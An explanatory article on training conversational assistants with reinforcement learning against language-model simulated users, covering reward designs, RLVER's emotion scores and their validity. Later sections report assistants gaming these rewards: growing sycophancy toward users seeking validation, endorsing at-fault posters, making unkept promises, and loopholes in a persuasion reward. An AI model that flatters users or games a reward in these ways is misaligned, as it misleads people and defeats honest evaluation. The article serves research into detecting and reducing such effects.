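# Simulated users as the source of reward in multi-turn reinforcement learning

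## How reinforcement learning with a simulated user works

Reinforcement learning with a simulated user trains a conversational assistant by having it talk to another language model instead of a person. Language models are programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The second model, the simulated user, plays a human who wants something, such as a refund or a plane ticket, and writes that human's side of the conversation. Afterwards, the training program gives the conversation a number, called the reward, and adjusts the assistant to make what it did in high-scoring conversations more likely.

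In a coupled design, the simulated user both carries on the conversation and produces the reward, for instance by rating its own satisfaction. In a decoupled design, the reward may come from a separate judge model that scores the transcript without taking part in the conversation, or from a program that compares the outcome with a known correct answer (a ground-truth check). All of these designs use the same training loop.

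### Why not train with people?

Simulated users are older than large language models, but earlier simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data and worked for only one form of recommendation, according to *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A general language model needs little more than a prompt to simulate a user. The survey defines the simulator's task as sampling the next utterance $u_t$ from a distribution $P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi)$, where $C_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far and $\Psi$ describes the person, such as their demographics, knowledge and personal circumstances.

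Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, that conversations with real people are costly to collect, difficult to reproduce and hard to scale. Reinforcement learning needs many of them. One training run in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) takes 16 tasks at a time and generates eight conversations for each, or 128 per batch. A hundred such batches would need 12,800 conversations, each with a partner who answers promptly. Simulated users are also safer, because a half-trained assistant never talks to a real person. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) mention safety alongside cost and scale in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*.

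Stored transcripts of human conversations would be cheaper still, but they record only how people answered an earlier assistant. If the assistant in training asks about baggage where the earlier one asked about dates, the transcript contains no reply. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *UserRL*, a training framework from Salesforce, that users change their intentions and constraints during a conversation, which a fixed dataset cannot fully capture. A simulated user can respond to whatever the current version of the assistant has just written. Conversations produced by the version of the model that training is about to update are called on-policy.

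### The loop, from hidden goal to update

At the start of each conversation, the training program draws a task and gives the simulated user a brief that the assistant cannot see. Suh and colleagues use a short statement of intent, which a language model extracted from real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent project that trains assistants in empathy, uses a much longer brief, with a persona, a background story, a conversation goal and a hidden intention that the simulated user must act on without revealing. In the customer-service tasks of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the brief sets the customer's identity, wishes and temperament. For example, one customer wants to return a water bottle and is "in debt and sad today, but very brief."

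The simulated user typically opens the conversation with a request. The assistant answers, and if the task involves software, it may first call a tool, for example to search a flight database. The simulated user then writes its next message based on the conversation and its brief. This continues until the simulated user outputs an end marker or the conversation reaches a turn limit. Suh and colleagues set the limit at five exchanges, which covers 91% of the WildChat conversations. Wang and colleagues also end the conversation if the simulated user's emotion score falls to zero.

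A rollout is one complete conversation between the assistant and the simulated user. The program computes a reward for each rollout, uses a batch of rollouts to update the assistant, and repeats the process with the updated model. The simulated user is usually frozen, meaning its parameters do not change during training.

The standard terms of reinforcement learning can be applied to conversation with some care. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next. For τ-bench, *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) divides the state into a snapshot of the database (orders, flights, balances) and the user's context (identity, preferences revealed so far, progress of the dialogue). The assistant sees only part of the state, because the user's brief is hidden and it can access the database only through tools. On its turn, the assistant takes an *action*, which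 is either a tool call or a message.

The *transition* is the step from one state to the next. After a tool call it is deterministic, because the same booking command on the same database always has the same effect. After a message it is random, because the simulated user samples its reply and may disclose a little more of the brief. For the assistant, then, the user is part of the environment, like the database. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions in text, accordingly groups a user's reply with a web page or a terminal's output. Suh and colleagues warn that a language model role-playing a user tends to be predictable, so its transitions are nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and lose patience.

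The *reward* can arrive at two points. A turn-level reward $r_t$ follows each assistant message; an end-of-conversation reward is a single number for the whole rollout. Designs with turn-level rewards still need to boil them down, and there are several ways of doing it. Qian and colleagues either add them up or compute a discounted sum,

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1,$$

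which favours early progress: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a point earned at the second turn counts for 0.90 and the same point at the sixth turn for 0.59. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a Google project, average the ratings over all turns. Wang and colleagues use the last emotion score alone, so a clumsy second turn costs nothing if the conversation recovers. These look like bookkeeping decisions, but in Qian and colleagues' experiments the way of scoring the whole conversation mattered more than the finer division of credit among its turns.

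### From reward to update

The most common update rule in this literature is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. It judges a rollout by comparison with others from the same starting point. For one task the assistant produces a group of rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each gets an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

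Suppose an assistant attempts the same booking eight times, earning 1 for each of two successes and 0 for each of six failures. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens the assistant wrote in the successful rollouts and lowers it for those in the failed ones. A clipping rule keeps each update small. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that standard GRPO assigns the same value to every token in a response. The decisive tool call and the closing pleasantry therefore receive equal credit.

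Under this formula, the assistant learns only from differences in reward between conversations that started the same way. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the group. (Qian and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If a simulated user gives every rollout in the group one extra point, the advantages don't change, because the mean rises by the same amount.

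Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds, trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come. PPO then compares the assistant's reward with that prediction instead of with a group average. The value model is typically about as large as the assistant, so it adds substantial memory and computation. Wang and colleagues tried both methods, with four rollouts per task for GRPO and one for PPO.

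A conversation also contains text that the assistant did not write, and the update leaves it out. Phan and colleagues put the simulated user's turns and the tool outputs into the history that the assistant reads, but exclude them from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *CriticSearch* (2025) does the same with the results that a search engine returns. The reason is visible in the probability of a whole conversation, which Naous and colleagues write as a product of user terms and assistant terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into two sums:

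$$\log P = \sum_t \log P_{\text{user}}(u_{t+1} \mid c_t) \;+\; \sum_t \log P_{\text{assistant}}(a_{t+1} \mid c_t, u_{t+1})$$

Here $c_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, $u$ is a user message, and $a$ is an assistant message. Training changes only the assistant's parameters, which appear only in the second sum when the simulated user is frozen. So the first sum contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. Including the user's tokens in the loss would wrongly train the assistant to write the user's messages.

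The assistant is not trained on the simulated user's turns, but each turn becomes part of what the assistant reads before its next message and affects the final reward. An assistant message that reliably draws a certain kind of reply therefore gets credit for that reply's effect on the reward.

The simulated user is usually frozen, but *SimRec* (2026), a system for conversational recommendation, can train it too. When an outside model acts as the simulated user, training updates the model only on the recommender's tokens. In self-play, a single set of parameters plays both roles under different prompts, and training optimises both for successful recommendation, so the simulated user changes along with the recommender.

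### One flight booking, scored three ways

Suppose the hidden brief is to book a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on a given date, with one checked bag. The route comes from a task in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which had real people play τ-bench customers. The other details and all the scores below are invented. The assistant produces two rollouts. In conversation A, it is courteous, reads the itinerary back and waits for a yes, but books the ticket without the bag. In conversation B, it books the right ticket with the bag, but never asks the customer to confirm.

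The simulated user's own report is the reward source most like a customer survey. It may be a rating, an emotion score or a statement that the task is done. Zhou and colleagues gave an actual survey to human participants and language models after each conversation, asking whether the task had succeeded, how efficient and human-like the assistant had seemed, and whether the customer would use it again. For example, a simulated user who does not notice the missing bag might give A four points out of five, and give B two because the purchase came without warning.

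A separate judge grades the transcript using a scoring guide. Suh and colleagues use two judge models, which each give a whole-number score from 0 to 10, and average the two scores. Their judges also see the user's intent, which is hidden from the assistant, so they can tell whether the assistant met the underlying need. In the flight example, a judge that can see the user's brief might mark A down for the bag and B down for the missing confirmation, and give both a 6.

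A ground-truth check can score a conversation without anyone judging its quality. τ-bench compares the final database with the single outcome that the brief and the airline's rules allow, and checks that the assistant's messages contain any required information. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. A fails because the number of bags in the reservation is wrong. B passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant like B may break the airline's rules by acting without explicit confirmation and still earn the full reward.

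| Source of reward | A: courteous, no bag | B: correct, no confirmation | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user's report (1–5) | 4 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Separate judge (0–10) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ground-truth check (0 or 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Every row of the table uses the same conversations, and the last two columns apply the GRPO formula to this group of two. The assistant moves towards A when the reward is the simulated user's report and towards B when it is the database check. The judge scores A and B equally, so its reward leaves the assistant unchanged.

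### Degrees of coupling

Coupled and decoupled are the ends of a scale, and actual systems sit at various points along it.

The rating and the simulated user's reply are most closely linked when a single model call produces both. In the system of Naous and colleagues, the simulated user begins each turn after the first with a private block of text that the assistant never sees. The block contains a thought about the assistant's last message, a rating from 1 to 5, a verdict on whether the assistant followed instructions, the kind of reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and a few words of feedback. The simulated user then writes its visible reply in the same pass. Because the rating comes first, the reply depends on it, and a message that follows a rating of 2 will tend to sound dissatisfied.

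Wang and colleagues call the same model twice per turn to simulate the user. The first prompt gives it the role of an emotion analyser, which reads the persona, the background and the dialogue and returns a change of between −10 and +10. The program uses this to update a running score from 0 to 100. The second prompt gives the model the role of an actor, who receives the analysis and a description of the current mood and writes the reply. Scoring and replying are separate steps, so each could be inspected or replaced on its own, but the score still affects the conversation. When it reaches 100, the simulated user may say thank you and goodbye. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

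Suh and colleagues use separate models to simulate the user and judge the conversation. A 14-billion-parameter model plays the user, and two judges from other model releases read the conversation only after it ends, so their output doesn't affect it. The separation is incomplete because the transcript they read includes the simulated user's messages.

Naous and colleagues also ran their system with the built-in rating replaced by the judgment of a separate 14-billion-parameter model, while the same simulated user still wrote the replies. That run took about 2.2 times as much computation. Avoiding the extra model call is a large part of coupling's practical appeal.

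A ground-truth check scores the outcome without relying on any model's judgment. In *SimRec*, the simulated user comments on each suggestion without knowing which item is correct, and the environment separately checks whether the suggested item is in the set of right answers. This requires a right answer to exist. Qian and colleagues built eight training environments with a common interface, and most have outcomes that a program can verify, such as a guessed object or a completed booking. The persuasion environment has no answer to look up, so completion there depends on whether the user's attitude has changed.

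## Satisfaction and emotion scores given by the simulated user

In the 1990s, researchers built spoken dialogue systems that let people check train times or listen to their email by phone, and they often asked callers to fill in a survey afterwards. *PARADISE*, an evaluation framework from 1997, used these surveys to fit a formula for satisfaction. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), the formula predicts a caller's satisfaction from a weighted sum of measures that a computer can log, such as whether the task succeeded and how long the dialogue took. Once developers had fitted the weights, they could estimate satisfaction for calls that nobody had rated.

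Formulas for predicting user satisfaction gave only rough estimates. The best formula in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* accounted for 55% of the variance in satisfaction with TOOT, a train-timetable system, and speech recognition accuracy contributed most to the prediction. A formula fitted to one system predicted ratings much better for some systems than for others, and it could not distinguish between groups of users.

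Reinforcement learning needs many ratings, but Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, called explicit user feedback "often unreliable and costly to collect" as a reward. They therefore trained a reward model alongside the dialogue system. The model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. These estimates suit active learning, in which a system requests a human label only when the label is likely to be informative. The method needed significantly fewer ratings and worked with noisy ones.

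A simulated user can score every conversation, and even every message, almost for free. It is less clear whether its scores are more reliable than the callers' scores, and most of the debate has been about RLVER, the empathy-training project by Wang and colleagues.

### How the simulated user arrives at a score

RLVER takes its simulated user from SAGE. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE to test how well assistants handle emotional conversations. A language model writes each character in advance. It writes the persona from a few personality keywords, three sentences the person might say to a friend, and an age, adding a name, an occupation, hobbies and a way of speaking. It writes the background from a theme and a hidden intention, describing what happened, who was in conflict with whom and what the character has already tried. The character also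 has an open goal, which in RLVER is to have a heart-to-heart talk.

Wang and colleagues also instruct the writing model to specify in the background which kinds of reply will raise the character's emotion and which will lower it. This matters for the reward because the simulated user applies these specifications, written before the conversation began, instead of reacting freely.

RLVER's 500 training scenarios divide almost evenly among eight hidden intentions. The character may want to hear that they were not at fault (66 scenarios), get help reflecting on their own part (66) or get a critical analysis of the problem (66). In the other scenarios, they want deep empathy (64), a patient listener (63), an explanation of other people's behaviour (60), practical advice (58) or praise for what they did (57).

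After each reply from the assistant, the simulated user answers a fixed series of questions about what the reply is meant to express, whether it fits the hidden intention, what the character is thinking, and how the character feels about the reply. It then outputs the change in the 0–100 emotion score. The new score determines which of five moods the character has in its next message. For instance, the mood is neutral between 40 and 70, and the character gives fairly negative feedback between 10 and 40.

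In an invented example, a simulated user plays a character who has quarrelled with a flatmate. If the character's hidden intention is to be told they were not at fault, "anyone would have reacted like that" might earn +7 and "perhaps you were both a little harsh" might earn −6. The same two replies could earn the opposite scores from a character who wants to reflect on the quarrel, and the assistant has to guess which character it is talking to.

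### What training on the score achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 played the user. Conversations lasted at most ten turns, though an appendix gives the limit as eight. They instructed the assistant to improve a friend's mood or grow closer to the friend. In half the runs, the assistant also had to write out its thoughts before each reply and received no reward if it didn't.

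The main test used 100 new support scenarios with the same eight hidden intentions, and DeepSeek-V3 again played the user. In the table, "success" means the emotion score reached 100, and "failure" means it ended below 10. The chit-chat column gives scores from a second test, in which the simulated user wants ordinary conversation instead of support.

| Assistant | Support score | Success | Failure | Chit-chat score |
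|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The best of the trained versions did about as well on emotional support as leading models of its time, and it kept most of its other abilities. Its score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 70.4 to 68.6 on following instructions, while its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0.

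The best version gained about 66 points on support but only 24 on chit-chat, while GPT-4o and Gemini scored about the same on both. So much of what the assistant learned seems specific to consoling this kind of simulated user.

### A stricter user produced worse assistants

A more demanding simulated user might train a better assistant. Wang and colleagues built a strict user by forbidding it to reveal its hidden intention. Its emotion score rises only when the assistant addresses that intention, whereas the standard user may also respond well to general encouragement that misses it. On the same sample of assistant replies, the standard user's score rose after 52.4% and the strict user's after 33.1%. The team then used PPO to train assistants with each user and tested every assistant with both users.

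| Training | Test with standard user | Test with strict user |
|---|---|---|
| Standard user, thinking | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Strict user, thinking | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard user, no thinking | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Strict user, no thinking | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the strict user gave worse results even on the strict test, so the standard user's leniency as an examiner cannot explain the whole difference. The paper's explanation is that a strict, reserved user gives a weak assistant too little feedback while it is still exploring. If nearly everything the assistant tries fails, it has few successes to learn from. The thinking assistant also became worse at offering solutions when trained with the strict user, probably because most of its conversations never reached the point where the user would welcome advice.

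The later *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used a demanding simulated user. The user is instructed not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly, and repeated strategies lose their effect after the second or third use. Two numbers track the user's negative emotion and trust in the assistant, and the final reward measures how far both have moved from the starting point towards a realistic good outcome. A score of 0 means that the user ended up no better or worse off. When Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, was trained with this final reward alone, its score rose from −22.4 to −4.9 and stopped improving after about 80 training steps.

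Zhu and colleagues then used the simulated user's changes of state to divide credit among the assistant's messages. The advantage of message $\tau$ becomes

$$A_\tau = A + \alpha\,(r_\tau - \bar r),$$

where $A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole conversation, $r_\tau$ is the improvement in the user's state after that message, $\bar r$ is the average improvement per message in the same conversation, and $\alpha$ is a weight, set to 15. Suppose a message lowers negative emotion by 8 points and raises trust by 4. The formula for $r_\tau$ averages the two and divides by 100, which gives 0.06. If the average message in that conversation achieved 0.02, this one gets an extra 15 × 0.04 = 0.6. Below-average messages lose the same total amount, so the conversation as a whole is worth no more than before. With this addition the model reached +22.4.

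The strict user in RLVER may therefore have failed partly because a single score at the end of the conversation gives little indication of which messages helped. The comparison is loose, since the two projects differ in simulator, model and training algorithm. *MICA* (2026), another project on emotional support, makes a related objection to scoring each reply by the user's current state, because a poor reply scores well if the user was already content and a strong reply scores badly if the user was desperate. MICA instead rewards the change in the user's state that each reply brings about.

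### In what sense the reward is verifiable

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable", a term from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where the reward is a ground-truth check. Wang and colleagues apply it to emotion because each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning about the persona, the history and the goals. They call the scores deterministic and present them as a way to avoid the opacity of learned reward models. They kept both "verifiable" and "deterministic" in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

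A reader can check in the log that the score fell, as the character sheet required, when the character wanted praise and the assistant gave a lecture. A bare number from a reward model can't be checked this way. But the check shows only that the score fits a written role, not that a person in the same situation would feel worse, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. DeepSeek-V3, which produces both the score and the reasons for it, is itself a learned network. Even a perfectly repeatable score could still be wrong in the same direction every time.

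By contrast, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable", since no reply is uniquely correct. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, take the same view of their AI companion and score it with separately trained reward models for empathy and human-likeness. When they trained the human-likeness model on isolated sentences, it encouraged replies that sounded human but made no sense in the conversation.

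Wang and colleagues defend the score mainly on the grounds that it correlates strongly with established psychological instruments. The figures come from SAGE, in which Zhang, Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a relationship such as that between counsellor and client, and 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally close the dialogue was.

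However, DeepSeek-V3, rather than clients, filled in the questionnaire by rating the simulated user's written inner thoughts against 12 statements. DeepSeek-V3 was also the default simulated user, so the same model wrote the thoughts, gave the emotion score and completed the questionnaire. The 0.82 therefore mainly shows that the score is consistent with the thoughts written to explain it. The other ratings are slightly more independent because they concern the dialogue itself, but DeepSeek-V3 produced those too.

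In a better test from the same paper, four annotators read 100 dialogue contexts, with the same information that the simulated user had, and judged whether the character's emotion should rise or fall. The simulated user agreed with an individual annotator 85.3% of the time on average, and with the majority 90% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, where guessing would give about half. The simulated user evidently predicts well what people think a fictional character would feel. But the annotators judged only the direction of the change, whereas the reward also depends on its size. Their disagreements also suggest that even the direction is not a verifiable fact.

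### The same kind of user trains and tests the assistant

A rise from 13.3 to 79.2 could mean that the assistant became better at consoling people, or only at consoling DeepSeek-V3 in this role. RLVER's main test cannot distinguish between the two because it uses the same user model, prompts and list of hidden intentions as training.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of model to play the user has little effect on how ordinary assistants rank. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had four different models play the user, and the resulting rankings of ten assistants had correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. But none of the ten had been trained on the score, and an assistant would learn a particular simulator's habits through such training.

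Zhu and colleagues trained assistants with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, then tested them with both Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in training. The eight-billion-parameter assistant gained 44.8 points with Qwen3-Max and 40.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about nine tenths as much. The 32-billion-parameter assistant gained 25.3 points with Qwen3-Max and 13.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, roughly half as much. The smaller assistant's shortfall was largest in scenes about comfort and rapport, which are the closest to RLVER's, and smaller in scenes where it had to admit a mistake or stick to a rule.

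Each simulated user also favoured assistants built on its own model. Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 assistants when it was also the simulated user, but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max as the user.

Zhu and colleagues then had 42 people play the user. Each took on a character, talked to two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better one, producing 4,416 comparisons in all. The human ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the Qwen3-Max ranking and 0.70 with the DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranking, leaving out each simulator's own model. This is the strongest support in this line of work for treating a simulated user's feelings as a stand-in for a person's reaction. However, people ranked two Gemini models first and second, well above where the simulated users placed them, apparently because people liked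 phrases such as "let's figure this out together". The comparisons also covered only the 15 off-the-shelf assistants and not the ones trained on the simulated user's score, so they could not show whether the trained assistants had learned to exploit that score.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER in 480 conversations with simulated users who gaslight, escalate or press for unconditional validation. The scoring penalised formulaic replies. The version trained with PPO and thinking scored 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. This counts against the idea that RLVER taught only a few pleasantries for friendly users. But the trained model was no better on a measure of how well it tracked the user's emotional state (p = 0.65). S K and colleagues limit their conclusions to this family of simulators.

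### Reply length, praise and reward hacking

Wang and colleagues conclude that their assistant learned empathy rather than tricks. Their most direct evidence is about reply length, because models that judge text often prefer longer answers and an assistant might raise its score by padding. The thinking version trained with PPO began with shorter replies than its non-thinking counterpart, and its replies grew longer only after it was scoring higher. The thinking version trained with GRPO gave shorter replies than its counterpart for most of the run.

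This rules out one way of gaming the reward, but an assistant could still flatter the user in short replies. DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the support strategies in the assistants' replies during training. Praise and deep empathy became much more common, with deep empathy rising more than eightfold in the thinking version trained with PPO. Advice and analysis of the problem remained rare. The paper interprets this as a move away from "low-effort shortcuts" towards real empathy, and notes that the average effect of praise changed from negative to strongly positive.

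That effect, however, is the average change in the emotion score after replies containing praise. It shows that praise was rewarded but doesn't establish that the praise was deserved. Praise also takes little effort. The paper acknowledges that the standard user may respond well to general encouragement even when it misses the hidden intention, which gives the assistant an incentive to encourage everyone. The paper also reports that assistants trained without thinking tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you". The PPO version without thinking nevertheless scored 61.7, compared with 62.7 for OpenAI's o3 model.

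In a separate assessment, a language model graded the assistants from 1 to 5 on empathic depth, insight into the core of the problem, crafting of solutions, adaptability of style and guidance of the dialogue. All the trained versions beat the original model on all five. The thinking version trained with PPO scored 3.56 for empathic depth and 3.44 for insight, while its non-thinking counterpart scored 3.77 for solutions, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about generic lines. These grades do not come from the emotion score, so they are additional evidence that the replies improved. But the grader is again a language model, and none of the five scales measures whether the assistant was honest or told the user something true but unwelcome.

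An example from Zhu and colleagues shows how a reply can please the simulated user without anyone checking that it is true. A customer demands a refund 35 days after buying something with a 14-day refund period. The untrained assistant repeats the rule until the customer gets angrier, and scores −0.81. The trained assistant asks what went wrong, promises to log a request for the missing feature and offers a credit, and scores +0.38. The trained assistant's conversation is plainly better if it can issue the credit. But the reward depends only on the customer's emotion and trust, so a promise can raise the score whether or not anyone keeps it.

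### Diverse users and a lower bar for agreement

Wang and colleagues also simulate users with a wide range of behaviours and intentions, which they expect to reduce reward hacking, because an assistant that meets only users who want comfort will learn to comfort everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what an assistant learns from such a mixture of users.

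They used RLVER's characters with a newer model, Qwen3.6, as the simulated user, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Between runs they changed only the share of users who privately want validation, which was 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. RLVER's share is 24.6%, which matches the 66 characters who want to hear that they were not at fault plus the 57 who want praise. They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had found half of the posters at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

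Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without validation-seekers, it endorsed 34–36%. Each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers in the mixture raised the rate by three to four points. Some versions of the posts ended by asking the assistant to say directly if the poster was in the wrong. This barely helped, as endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points with the request and by 13 without it.

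An assistant might endorse more people because it can no longer tell who is at fault, or because it needs less persuading to agree. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the assistant endorses and $F$ the share of at-fault posters. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Discrimination, $d'$, measures how differently the assistant treats the two groups, and the criterion, $c$, measures how reluctant it is to endorse anyone. The untrained model has $H = 0.61$ and $F = 0.34$, so $d'$ is about 0.69 and $c$ about 0.07. Going from no validation-seekers to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46, while $d'$ rose slightly. If $d'$ had stayed exactly the same, that shift alone would take endorsement to about 77% for posters who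 were not at fault and 52% for those who were. The assistant distinguishes the two groups as well as ever, and agrees with more of both.

Part of the explanation is that the assistant could not see users' goals. Predictions of a user's goal from their opening message reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. An assistant that cannot tell who wants agreement does best, on average, by agreeing more readily with everyone. During training, the assistant's endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues let the assistant see each user's goal, it endorsed at least 96% of posters with a validation-seeking goal, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter than the original model with at-fault posters who had other goals. Including users with varied goals therefore did not stop the validation-seekers'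 preferences from affecting how the assistant treated everyone else when those goals were hidden.

In another experiment relevant to the choice between coupled and decoupled designs, the team replaced the emotion score with a 1–10 rating of the whole conversation. The rating came from a model call that saw neither the user's profile nor the emotion score. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap in endorsement between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none shrank only from 17 points to 13. The rater could still read the user's pleased or displeased replies, and its ratings correlated with the emotion scores at 0.76.

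Common tests do not detect the change. Scores on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, did not vary systematically with the share of validation-seekers, and the trained Qwen models stayed within about four points of the original on a standard test of sycophancy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports a broadly similar result without simulated users. Training the same base model on single messages with a different empathy reward raised its score on a counselling benchmark from 3.59 to 3.92 but did not correct its sycophancy.

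The effect also appears in assistants that other teams have released, though less consistently. RLVER's published GRPO model endorsed at-fault posters who had asked for honesty more often than its base model did, by three to six points depending on which judge labelled the replies. Five of the six usable models that Zhang, Xie and colleagues examined showed an increase under both judges. The sixth was one of the two models for which they had predicted an increase. These models differ from their base models in data and algorithm as well as reward, so the controlled runs are stronger evidence. However, those runs rely mostly on one small model and one simulator, and the models were trained in Chinese but tested on single replies to English posts.

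The advice is to audit and report the mixture of simulated users as carefully as the reward function, or to add simulated users who reward being challenged. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tried penalising endorsement directly, but the results varied so much between otherwise identical runs that they do not offer it as a fix.

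## Claims of completion and changes of mind as reward

A reward can also depend on an event in the conversation, such as the simulated user saying the task is done, sending a stop signal, or announcing a change of mind. Such an event seems more objective than a feeling, since a refund has either been agreed or it hasn't. But if the language model playing the customer decides whether the event really happened, it can output "all sorted, thanks" when no refund has been agreed.

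### From a stored goal to a model's judgment

The first simulators for task-oriented dialogue followed rules. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes them as defining a goal and an agenda of pending actions that dictated the user's next move. For a restaurant booking, the goal might specify a cheap Italian place with a table for four, and the agenda would list what the user had yet to say or ask. With the goal stored this way, a program can compute success by comparing the booking with each requirement, without needing the simulated user's opinion.

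A language-model user is given its goal in prose and has to infer from the conversation how much of it is done. The rule for stopping is usually a sentence in the prompt. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a test of assistants that use tools, the simulated user must reply with a fixed completion signal once the task is "fully satisfied". The looser role-playing prompt in Suh and colleagues' experiments calls for the stop signal when the user believes the goal has been solved or decides that the assistant cannot help any further. Because both cases produce the same signal, a reward based on the signal alone would also reward the assistant when the user gives up.

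*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model an agenda again. A parser turns the written goal into a stack of tasks. On each turn, a language model can add a task, remove one that the conversation has dealt with, modify one or leave the stack unchanged, and then it writes the user's message. On the retail tasks of a later version of τ-bench, this raised a 235-billion-parameter simulator's score for faithful behaviour from 73.1 to 91.3. The agenda makes the simulator less likely to lose track of a task, but a language model still controls when tasks are removed, so it could mistakenly remove the request for the checked bag before the assistant has added it.

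### One suite with both kinds of reward

One of the eight environments in Qian and colleagues' UserRL, called PersuadeGym, rewards a change of mind. The simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a controversial statement, and the assistant has to argue against it. After each argument, a single model call returns the user's private reasoning, its reply and its stance on a seven-step scale from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree". The reward for the turn is

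$$r_t = \frac{\text{levels moved towards disagreement}}{6}.$$

Moving from "Strongly Agree" to "Neutral" is three levels and earns a reward of 0.5. Staying at the same level or moving back earns nothing. The conversation ends when the user strongly disagrees or the turns run out.

The reward does not depend on whether the assistant's arguments are true. The user is prompted to be critical and to point out fallacies, but has no source for checking an invented statistic. The assistant also argues against the statement regardless of its merits. There may be a simpler loophole too. If the program measures each move from the previous stance, the assistant earns a reward every time a wavering user goes from "Agree" to "Neutral", with no penalty when the user goes back to "Agree".

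The other seven environments have something outside the conversation to compare the result with.

| Environment | The assistant's task | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| FunctionGym | Work out a hidden rule for combining numbers | A program compares the answer with the correct number |
| TauGym | Handle τ-bench customer-service requests | τ-bench's own scoring |
| TravelGym | Find out preferences and choose travel options | A model classifies the questions; the environment compares choices with the stored best options |
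| TelepathyGym | Guess what the user is thinking of | A model compares the guess with the stored answer |
| TurtleGym | Explain the hidden twist in a strange story | A model scores the explanation against weighted criteria |
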